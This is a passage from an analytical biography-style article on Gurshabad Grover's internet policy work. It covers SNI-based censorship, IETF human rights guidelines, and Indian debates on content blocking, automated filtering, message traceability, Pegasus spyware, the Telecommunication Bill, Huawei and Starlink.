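Encrypting SNI would defeat the SNI blocking that Jio relied on, but it would not hide the server's IP address, which can identify a site that does not share its server. It would not, for instance, have restored the connections to Telegram's IP addresses that failed in June 2026. It also needs encrypted DNS, or the ISP can read and falsify the earlier DNS lookup. RFC 9620 therefore describes these measures as offering only "some level of resistance".

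### The January 2024 talk and other participation

On 17 January 2024, Grover spoke at a three-day online workshop on barriers to internet access organised by the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical direction. His slides, *Online censorship in India, Pakistan and Indonesia* (Grover, 2024), raise questions for future research about whether blocking orders will shift to public DNS services, particular protocols and virtual private networks (VPNs) as the IETF encrypts more traffic.

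Much of the talk repeated his fellowship research, but it also distinguished three places where censorship can happen: ISPs, the exchanges where networks meet, and international lines. Each can be owned by the state or a private company. On Pakistan, the slides cite evidence from 2013 that a state-backed exchange may have filtered traffic, but add that a 2016 study did not mention it. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Barriers to Internet Access of Services*, the official workshop report by Kühlewind, Dhody and Knodel, leaves out this doubt and describes blocking at exchanges as something researchers had observed. The slides also link Indonesian ISPs' discretion to block sites to rules from 2020, whereas his fellowship summary had linked it to the 2014 regulations.

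According to Kühlewind and colleagues, all the speakers on censorship wanted ISPs to tell users about blocks and blocklists to be public and open to audit. The workshop's conclusions included a suggestion to develop protocols that make filtering more transparent. This is close to the guideline on censorship resistance, but it did not commit the IETF to anything.

Grover also wrote an article for the Council of European National Top-Level Domain Registries that, according to his website, covers the IETF's Messaging Layer Security working group and end-to-end encryption in the European Union (Grover). Messaging Layer Security lets members of a group chat encrypt messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them. RFC 9620 later used it as an example of good practice, because the service can deliver messages without access to their content.

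The Public Interest Technology Group, which Grover co-chaired, brings together people from universities, companies and civil society who work on internet infrastructure. Participants formed it at an IETF meeting in Berlin in 2016, and it has since expanded to other standards bodies, including the World Wide Web Consortium. Unlike the IETF, it is not open to everyone, and according to the group, new members need a nomination from a current one. It funds travel to standards meetings for people from underrepresented groups. The group's *Tackling tech consolidation from the inside* (2025) describes its first "unconference", held beside the IETF meeting in Dublin in November 2024, on surveillance, censorship and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

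Grover lists membership of the critical infrastructure lab's advisory board among his positions. The lab advises policymakers, including the European Union and the City of Amsterdam, according to the University of Amsterdam's *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026). In one experiment, it generates electricity from bacteria in jars of mud to explore how people might design technology around a small, fixed supply of energy.

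### Whether the guidelines can protect rights

There is little evidence on whether human rights reviews have changed protocols. Before RFC 9620 was published, the IETF's steering group checked the draft for conflicts with the IETF's own work. One member, Roman Danyliw, objected to a passage saying that people had "tried, and tested" the guidelines and linking to a collection of reviews. Some reviews recommended changes to IETF drafts, including drafts on software updates for connected devices. According to the IETF (2024), Danyliw had not traced whether the authors had made the changes, and suggested removing the link. He withdrew the objection on 12 February 2024, the day ten Oever uploaded a new version. RFC 9620 still describes the guidelines as tried and tested, but that passage no longer contains the link.

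A review of a draft on DNS led to a change in the guidelines. Grover and ten Oever's 2020 slides credit the reviewer, Karan, with a question they added about a document's intended status. He is probably the Karan Saini whom RFC 9620 thanks for his reviews. The example shows that Grover and ten Oever learned from using the questions, which is a weaker result than making a protocol safer.

It is also unclear how much reviewers have used RFC 9620 since its publication. The research group was still producing work in November 2025, when it updated a draft on technology and intimate partner violence. According to the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc)*, that draft and three others have since expired, and the group has published only two RFCs, 8280 and 9620.

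Even a review that changed a protocol might do little for human rights. In *Requiem for a Dream*, Mueller and Badiei (2019) argue that rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement, and that claims about the power of internet architecture oversimplify how technology and society affect each other. They support this with two case studies of standards work that involved rights issues. In *The Would-Be Technocracy*, Badiei and Fidler (2021) likewise reject "design determinism" and want researchers to assess protocols in the context of their use. Badiei also contributed reviews and suggestions to RFC 9620, which acknowledges her under a different spelling of her surname.

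The two RFCs accept part of this criticism. In 2017 ten Oever and Cath called secure and reliable connectivity "necessary (although not sufficient)" for exercising rights such as free expression. The March 2019 draft warned that nobody can judge a protocol's effects from its design alone, and RFC 9620 kept the warning. Ten Oever has also acknowledged the power of business, describing the internet in a report on the Ford Foundation's website as mostly private infrastructure, run by companies that have not made human rights their top priority. Cath and Floridi were more hopeful that standards bodies could build human rights principles into technical design.

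Grover's research on India supports a limited case for better protocols. Encrypting the SNI field would remove one blocking method, but the legal duty to block and the secrecy of most orders would remain.

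## Arguments on speech, surveillance and foreign technology

Grover has argued mainly in newspapers and on legal websites for changing India's blocking laws. His articles, many of them co-written, also cover state surveillance and India's dependence on foreign technology. Several disclose that CIS received research grants from Facebook, which had a commercial interest in some of the rules he criticised.

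### Automated filtering

Draft rules from 2018 would have required intermediaries to use automated tools to find and remove unlawful content. Barata (2019) examined this proposal in *Submission Regarding the Draft IT Intermediaries Guidelines Proposed in India*. Grover, Hickok and colleagues (2019) wrote CIS's response to the draft. Grover and Anna Liz Thomas later discussed the subject in Law and Other Things' *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour*, which CIS posted on its site on 29 November 2020.

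In the post, Grover and Thomas respond to T. Prashant Reddy, who had argued for filtering in a law journal. Section 79 protects a company from liability only if it observes "due diligence" and also follows the government's guidelines. Reddy argued that due diligence was a separate duty, and that it could require companies to look for unlawful content themselves. Grover and Thomas largely accepted that the duty was separate, because the word "also" would be redundant if the guidelines contained the whole duty. They rejected the claim that it could require companies to look for unlawful content. The parliamentary committee whose report Reddy relied on had online marketplaces and auction sites in mind, and nothing in its report extended filtering to every intermediary.

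A company under a duty to filter could use keyword filters, which search for particular words, hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, or machine-learning systems, which estimate whether new material resembles earlier examples. Grover and Thomas name all three but don't compare their error rates. They argue that a general duty would be too vague and broad whichever tool a company chose, and that services with end-to-end encryption could not comply. The claim about encryption is too strong, because a company could filter messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, although that would weaken the privacy encryption is meant to provide.

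Their main objection is that compulsory filtering would let software decide what is illegal, which they consider a job for the government and the courts. They call such filtering "state censorship by proxy". They read the Supreme Court's judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) as holding that a company has to act on unlawful content only after a court order.

They also expected filters to remove too much. Their evidence was a study by Rishabh Dara, who sent companies clearly frivolous takedown notices and found that most complied. Because the study tested responses to complaints rather than filters, the prediction that filtering would do far more harm is an extrapolation. The government's final rules of 2021 were narrower than the draft, requiring large platforms to try to use automated tools against depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and against copies of material already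 taken down.

The post treats machine learning only as one kind of filter and makes no wider argument about artificial intelligence.

### Secret takedowns and due process

In February 2020, Grover and his CIS colleague Torsha Sarkar published two articles on takedown orders. The first, *Content takedown and users' rights* in The Leaflet, describes what happened when Jio customers lost access to Indian Kanoon, a search engine for legal documents. Jio told the site's founder that the government had ordered the block and withdrawn the order the same evening. In response to an information request, the telecommunications department said it had no information about any such order. The second article appeared on the news site Scroll on 15 February, under a headline that called the government's use of the law arbitrary.

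The Supreme Court took the opposing view in *Shreya Singhal*, where it upheld Section 69A. It found the grounds for blocking narrow and the safeguards sufficient, partly because officials must record their reasons in writing, which lets people challenge an order in court. Sarkar and Grover reply that people cannot challenge reasons they are not allowed to read. They cite the case of Tanul Thakur, whose satirical website calculated a "dowry" from a groom's salary and education. The government blocked the site without giving him a hearing, and the electronics ministry cited confidentiality when he asked for the order.

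The article recommends that the government contact creators before blocking their work and let them see the order afterwards. It also recommends that companies refuse orders that fall outside Section 69A, such as those based on obscenity. This is risky for companies, because refusing a valid order can lead to up to seven years in prison.

Grover and Divyansha Sehgal tested the claim about hearings in their paper *Online Censorship*. Between November 2021 and March 2022, they interviewed eight creators and organisations whose content the government had blocked. Only two had received notice of a hearing, and the researchers had approached those two because both had already published their notices. The true share may therefore be lower than a quarter, though eight interviews are too few for a reliable estimate. Official figures support the general finding. In 2021 the government blocked 6,096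 web addresses and 347 apps, while the committee responsible held 39 hearings.

A right to a hearing would not help everyone. Both organisations that received notice, Stand with Kashmir and bannedthought.net, did not attend because they could not afford a legal fight and feared for their representatives' safety. Three environmental campaigns had their websites blocked in 2020 while encouraging the public to comment on draft environmental rules. One of them, Let India Breathe, had been getting up to 200,000 visitors a day. All three sites came back after press coverage and legal pressure, and Sehgal and Grover conclude that creators without an audience would probably stay blocked. Thakur's site, however, was still unavailable in 2022 despite wide coverage.

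The paper also compares India with four other countries:

| Country | Safeguards against wrongful blocking |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Platforms generally have to remove content only on a court order, and must tell the creator why |
| Pakistan | Anyone harmed by an order can ask the regulator to review it and then appeal to a high court |
| Russia | The hosting company must notify the site's owner, who can go to court |
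| South Africa | The law has no procedural safeguards, but the government seldom asks for removals |

Sehgal and Grover conclude that only South Africa's safeguards are at least as weak as India's. But in 2021, Google received four takedown requests from South Africa and 3,643 from India. They compare mostly statutes and judgments, which makes Russia look better than its practice would. Some of the judgments they cite on Russia came from the European Court of Human Rights, and Russia left the European Convention in September 2022.

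The Delhi High Court has since required the ministry to give Thakur a copy of the order and a hearing. The Karnataka High Court, however, has upheld orders against entire user accounts as well as individual posts, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

### Too much removal and too little

Grover also co-wrote a 2021 report on online caste-hate speech, which addressed the opposite harm, platforms leaving abuse online. The two concerns conflict if the only remedy for abuse is stronger powers to delete content. A broader law could harm the people it was meant to protect. Manogna, Sarkar, Grover and colleagues (2020) warned in *Censorship* that Indian authorities had misused hate speech laws against marginalised communities and dissenters. In 2012, police in Maharashtra arrested two young women after one posted on Facebook criticising a shutdown of transport and services and the other liked the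 post.

His post with Thomas suggests a way to reconcile the two. Companies would regularly assess their effects on human rights, with heavier duties for larger companies and where risks are greater. They would also explain their decisions and let users challenge them. A platform could then be at fault both for ignoring caste abuse and for deleting lawful speech. The system would still leave many difficult decisions to companies that Grover and Thomas say already have too much influence over public debate.

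### Tracing encrypted messages

Traceability would let the authorities find out who first sent a message on an encrypted service such as WhatsApp. In *A judicial overreach into matters of regulation*, published in *The Hindu* on 27 August, Grover (2019) criticised the Madras High Court for taking up the issue. The petitioners had originally wanted people to link their email and social media accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, or another official identity document. The court ruled out linking Aadhaar to social media and turned to traceability on WhatsApp instead. Grover considered this a policy question for the electronics ministry, which had already published draft rules on it. He had also criticised the same court in *Hindustan Times* over the interim order that led to a ban on downloading TikTok.

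The argument for traceability is that it would make police work easier, as Suresh (2019) reported in *Why the Madras HC case on WhatsApp traceability could have wider ramifications*. Grover agreed that investigating cybercrime was a serious problem, but blamed the slow process of getting data from foreign companies. A request under India's treaty with the United States could take months. He recommended an agreement under the American CLOUD Act, which would make requests faster but would first require India to reform its surveillance laws. He also thought India could bargain by threatening to make companies store data locally.

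Quicker access to account records would not reveal who first sent a WhatsApp message, so these proposals only partly address the police's concerns. The article also barely discusses whether traceability can coexist with encryption. In 2021 the ministry adopted rules requiring large messaging services to identify a message's "first originator" in response to a court order or decryption request. This met Grover's objection to a court making the policy but left the privacy problem unresolved. WhatsApp and Facebook challenged the rule in court, and EFF, an American digital rights group, considers it incompatible with strong encryption.

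### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can read the information on a person's phone. After it emerged that attackers had used it against Indian lawyers and activists, Grover and Rajwade argued in *Revelations of hacking call for a relook at India's surveillance regime* (*The Indian Express*, 25 December 2019) that an Indian agency had probably bought it. NSO said it sold only to state agencies, and many targets worked on Indian issues of little interest to a foreign government, though both points are circumstantial. A former home secretary gave more direct evidence, telling the Committee to Protect Journalists that Pegasus was "available and used" in India, according to CPJ's *Lawyer Apar Gupta* (2021).

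Grover and Tanaya Rajwade argue that no agency may hack a device under Indian law, regardless of who bought the spyware. India's 2009 surveillance rules define interception as acquiring information "through the use of any means", which could cover hacking. However, the rules cannot permit what their parent Act forbids, and the Information Technology Act makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, with no exception for the police. They also argue that surveillance by agencies without a basis in statute, such as the Intelligence Bureau, is unconstitutional.

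They accepted that encryption might make state hacking necessary and that Parliament might have to allow it on "extremely limited grounds", with oversight by judges and legislators.

The government never confirmed or denied using Pegasus. The minister told Parliament in 2019 that officials had followed standard procedures. In 2021 the solicitor general told the Supreme Court that terrorists must not learn which software the state uses, according to Business Standard. The court ordered an inquiry that October. Its technical committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined, but could not establish that it was Pegasus.

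### The Telecommunication Bill

The draft Telecommunication Bill of September 2022 was meant to replace colonial laws on telegraphs and radio. In *The Indian Telecommunication Bill Engenders Security and Privacy Risks*, a Lawfare article published on 8 March, Kulshrestha and Grover (2023) traced most of the bill's problems to its definition of telecommunications, which included email, messaging and other internet services. Rules for telephone companies would therefore have applied to these services too, and each would have needed a licence, including small services that people run for themselves.

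One clause of the draft bill required services to show recipients who had sent a message. Supporters expected this to reduce harassment by unwanted callers, according to The Leaflet's *Draft Indian Telecommunication Bill, 2022 is intrusive, and inconsistent with digitisation*. Kulshrestha and Grover agreed that the requirement made sense on mobile networks, where callers often fake their numbers. On Signal or the whistleblowing system SecureDrop, it would have exposed people who depend on anonymity. Telecommunications operators had argued that online services did the same job as theirs and should fall under the same law. Kulshrestha and Grover considered this a misunderstanding, because ordinary telephone calls cannot offer comparable privacy.

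Another clause required services to hand over communications on request, which a provider of end-to-end encryption cannot do because it does not hold the keys. India's 2009 rules had limited the duty to encryption that a company controls, and the article recommended a similar limit. It also recommended that judges approve surveillance and that the government notify targets once doing so would no longer defeat the purpose. Finally, it called for an exception for good-faith security research, since the bill's offence of unauthorised access could have covered researchers who test networks for weaknesses.

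Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act in December 2023. The Act dropped the draft's list of online services, but its definition of telecommunication is broad enough that it may still cover them. It also kept the government's wide powers to intercept and restrict communications without a judge's approval.

### Monitoring at work

*Little Tech Goes Global* (Negrón, 2025) covers surveillance by employers. The American labour rights organisation Coworker.org published the report on 3 June 2025. It examines algorithmic management (the use of software to direct, monitor and assess workers) in Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The report includes more than 150 start-ups and regional companies, according to *Worker Surveillance Tech Is Surging In Global South, Thanks To VC Money* (People of Color in Tech, 2025).

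Delivery and ride-hailing workers face location tracking and facial recognition, and some companies use models to predict union activity. Sanitation workers have had to wear "wellness" devices and pay fines for resting. The report calls for stronger enforcement of privacy law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which popularised the term "Little Tech", argues that excessive regulation stifles innovation by small companies.

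Grover is one of nine listed contributors. Coworker.org's summary does not identify who wrote which part, so the report's claims about artificial intelligence cannot be attributed to him individually.

### Huawei

In 2019 the United States was pressing other countries to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. In *The Huawei bogey*, published in *The Indian Express* on 30 May, Grover (2019) argued that India should prove that Huawei was helping the Chinese government through its products before banning it. He accepted that Beijing had influence over Chinese companies, but the United States had also intercepted American companies' equipment to insert vulnerabilities and had compelled companies to assist its intelligence agencies. He thought a ban based on American signals would weaken India's strategic autonomy.

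He also considered it too expensive for India to make all its own equipment. He preferred work on open technical standards, which let buyers understand how equipment should behave. But buyers can't tell from a standard whether a particular device follows it, and Grover acknowledged that they can't always audit what they buy.

Kewalramani and Kanisetti (2019), in *5G, Huawei & Geopolitics*, argued that India should weigh the economic benefits of Chinese equipment against national security and geopolitical aims. A commentary in ThePrint went further and called for a ban, citing China's National Intelligence Law and its border conflict with India. On this view, waiting for proof is a mistake because a hostile state might not exploit its access until a crisis. India eventually left Huawei off its list of approved vendors for 5G trials, as Singh (2021) noted in *The equities of telco cyber exploitation*.

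### Starlink

Grover took a much more suspicious view of an American company in April 2025, in The Diplomat's *The National Security Implications of Starlink's Entry Into India*. Starlink, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, provides internet access by satellite. Airtel and Jio had just announced partnerships with it. The argument against relying on the company has four premises:

| Premise | What the article documents | What Grover infers |
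|---|---|---|
| Cost | Starlink had over 7,000 satellites, with an average life of five years | Without heavy subsidy, it is too expensive for a major role in most developing countries |
| US surveillance law | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows surveillance of non-Americans, and a 2024 amendment covers more companies | US agencies could obtain all Indian traffic that Starlink handles |
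| Military contracts | SpaceX's Starshield business agreed to build a spy satellite network for a US intelligence agency | Starshield and Starlink could connect to each other |
| Leverage | US negotiators threatened to cut off Starlink in Ukraine during talks on minerals | The United States could put similar pressure on India |

The leverage premise has the best support because it rests on something that had already happened. For the surveillance premise, Grover establishes that the legal power exists but cites no instance of Starlink handing over Indian data. The claim about "all" traffic is also overstated, since Section 702 requires agencies to target particular foreigners for intelligence purposes. Grover notes that encryption would hide most content but leave details exposed, such as which services a person used and when. He also acknowledges that outsiders don't know how separate Starshield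 is from Starlink.

One argument for Starlink is that half of India's population lacks internet access. The Internet Governance Project says that building networks in remote areas can cost 10 to 20 times as much as in cities, but that satellite service may be too expensive for many people there. Grover accepted that satellites could help in remote and hilly regions. He preferred companies that sell capacity to local ISPs, which can work with fewer satellites.

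In May 2025, the government responded to the security risks with new licence conditions for satellite companies. These require the companies to send Indian traffic through gateways in India and forbid them to copy or decrypt Indian data abroad. They also give Indian agencies real-time monitoring, extend website blocking to satellite connections and let the authorities order services cut during hostilities. The conditions address some of Grover's concerns about foreign access but expand the domestic powers he has criticised for years.

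Starlink received its operating licence in June 2025 and clearance from the space regulator in July. In January 2026 the regulator refused Starlink's second-generation satellites, which can connect directly to phones, and limited approval to the first-generation system of 4,408 satellites. Takshashila Institution's *Starlink and Risks for India* concludes that the licence conditions rely heavily on the company's assurances. India cannot independently check how data moves between satellites, and SpaceX still decides whether the service stays on.

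The Huawei and Starlink articles both favor India's autonomy and distrust American influence, but they apply different standards of evidence. In 2019 Grover did not think Beijing's legal power over Huawei justified restrictions without proof of misconduct. The 2025 Starlink article treats Washington's legal power over SpaceX as a central reason to avoid dependence on the company, without proof that it had spied on Indians. By Grover's earlier standard, the risk of surveillance would not justify keeping Starlink out.

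The difference is partly defensible, because an Indian operator runs the equipment it buys from Huawei, whereas SpaceX runs Starlink's network itself and can switch it off from abroad. The 2025 article also does not demand a ban, and it criticises the lack of a systematic risk assessment. But Huawei's equipment also needs updates and maintenance, which gives the supplier some leverage, and the 2019 article does not consider what would happen if Beijing used that leverage.
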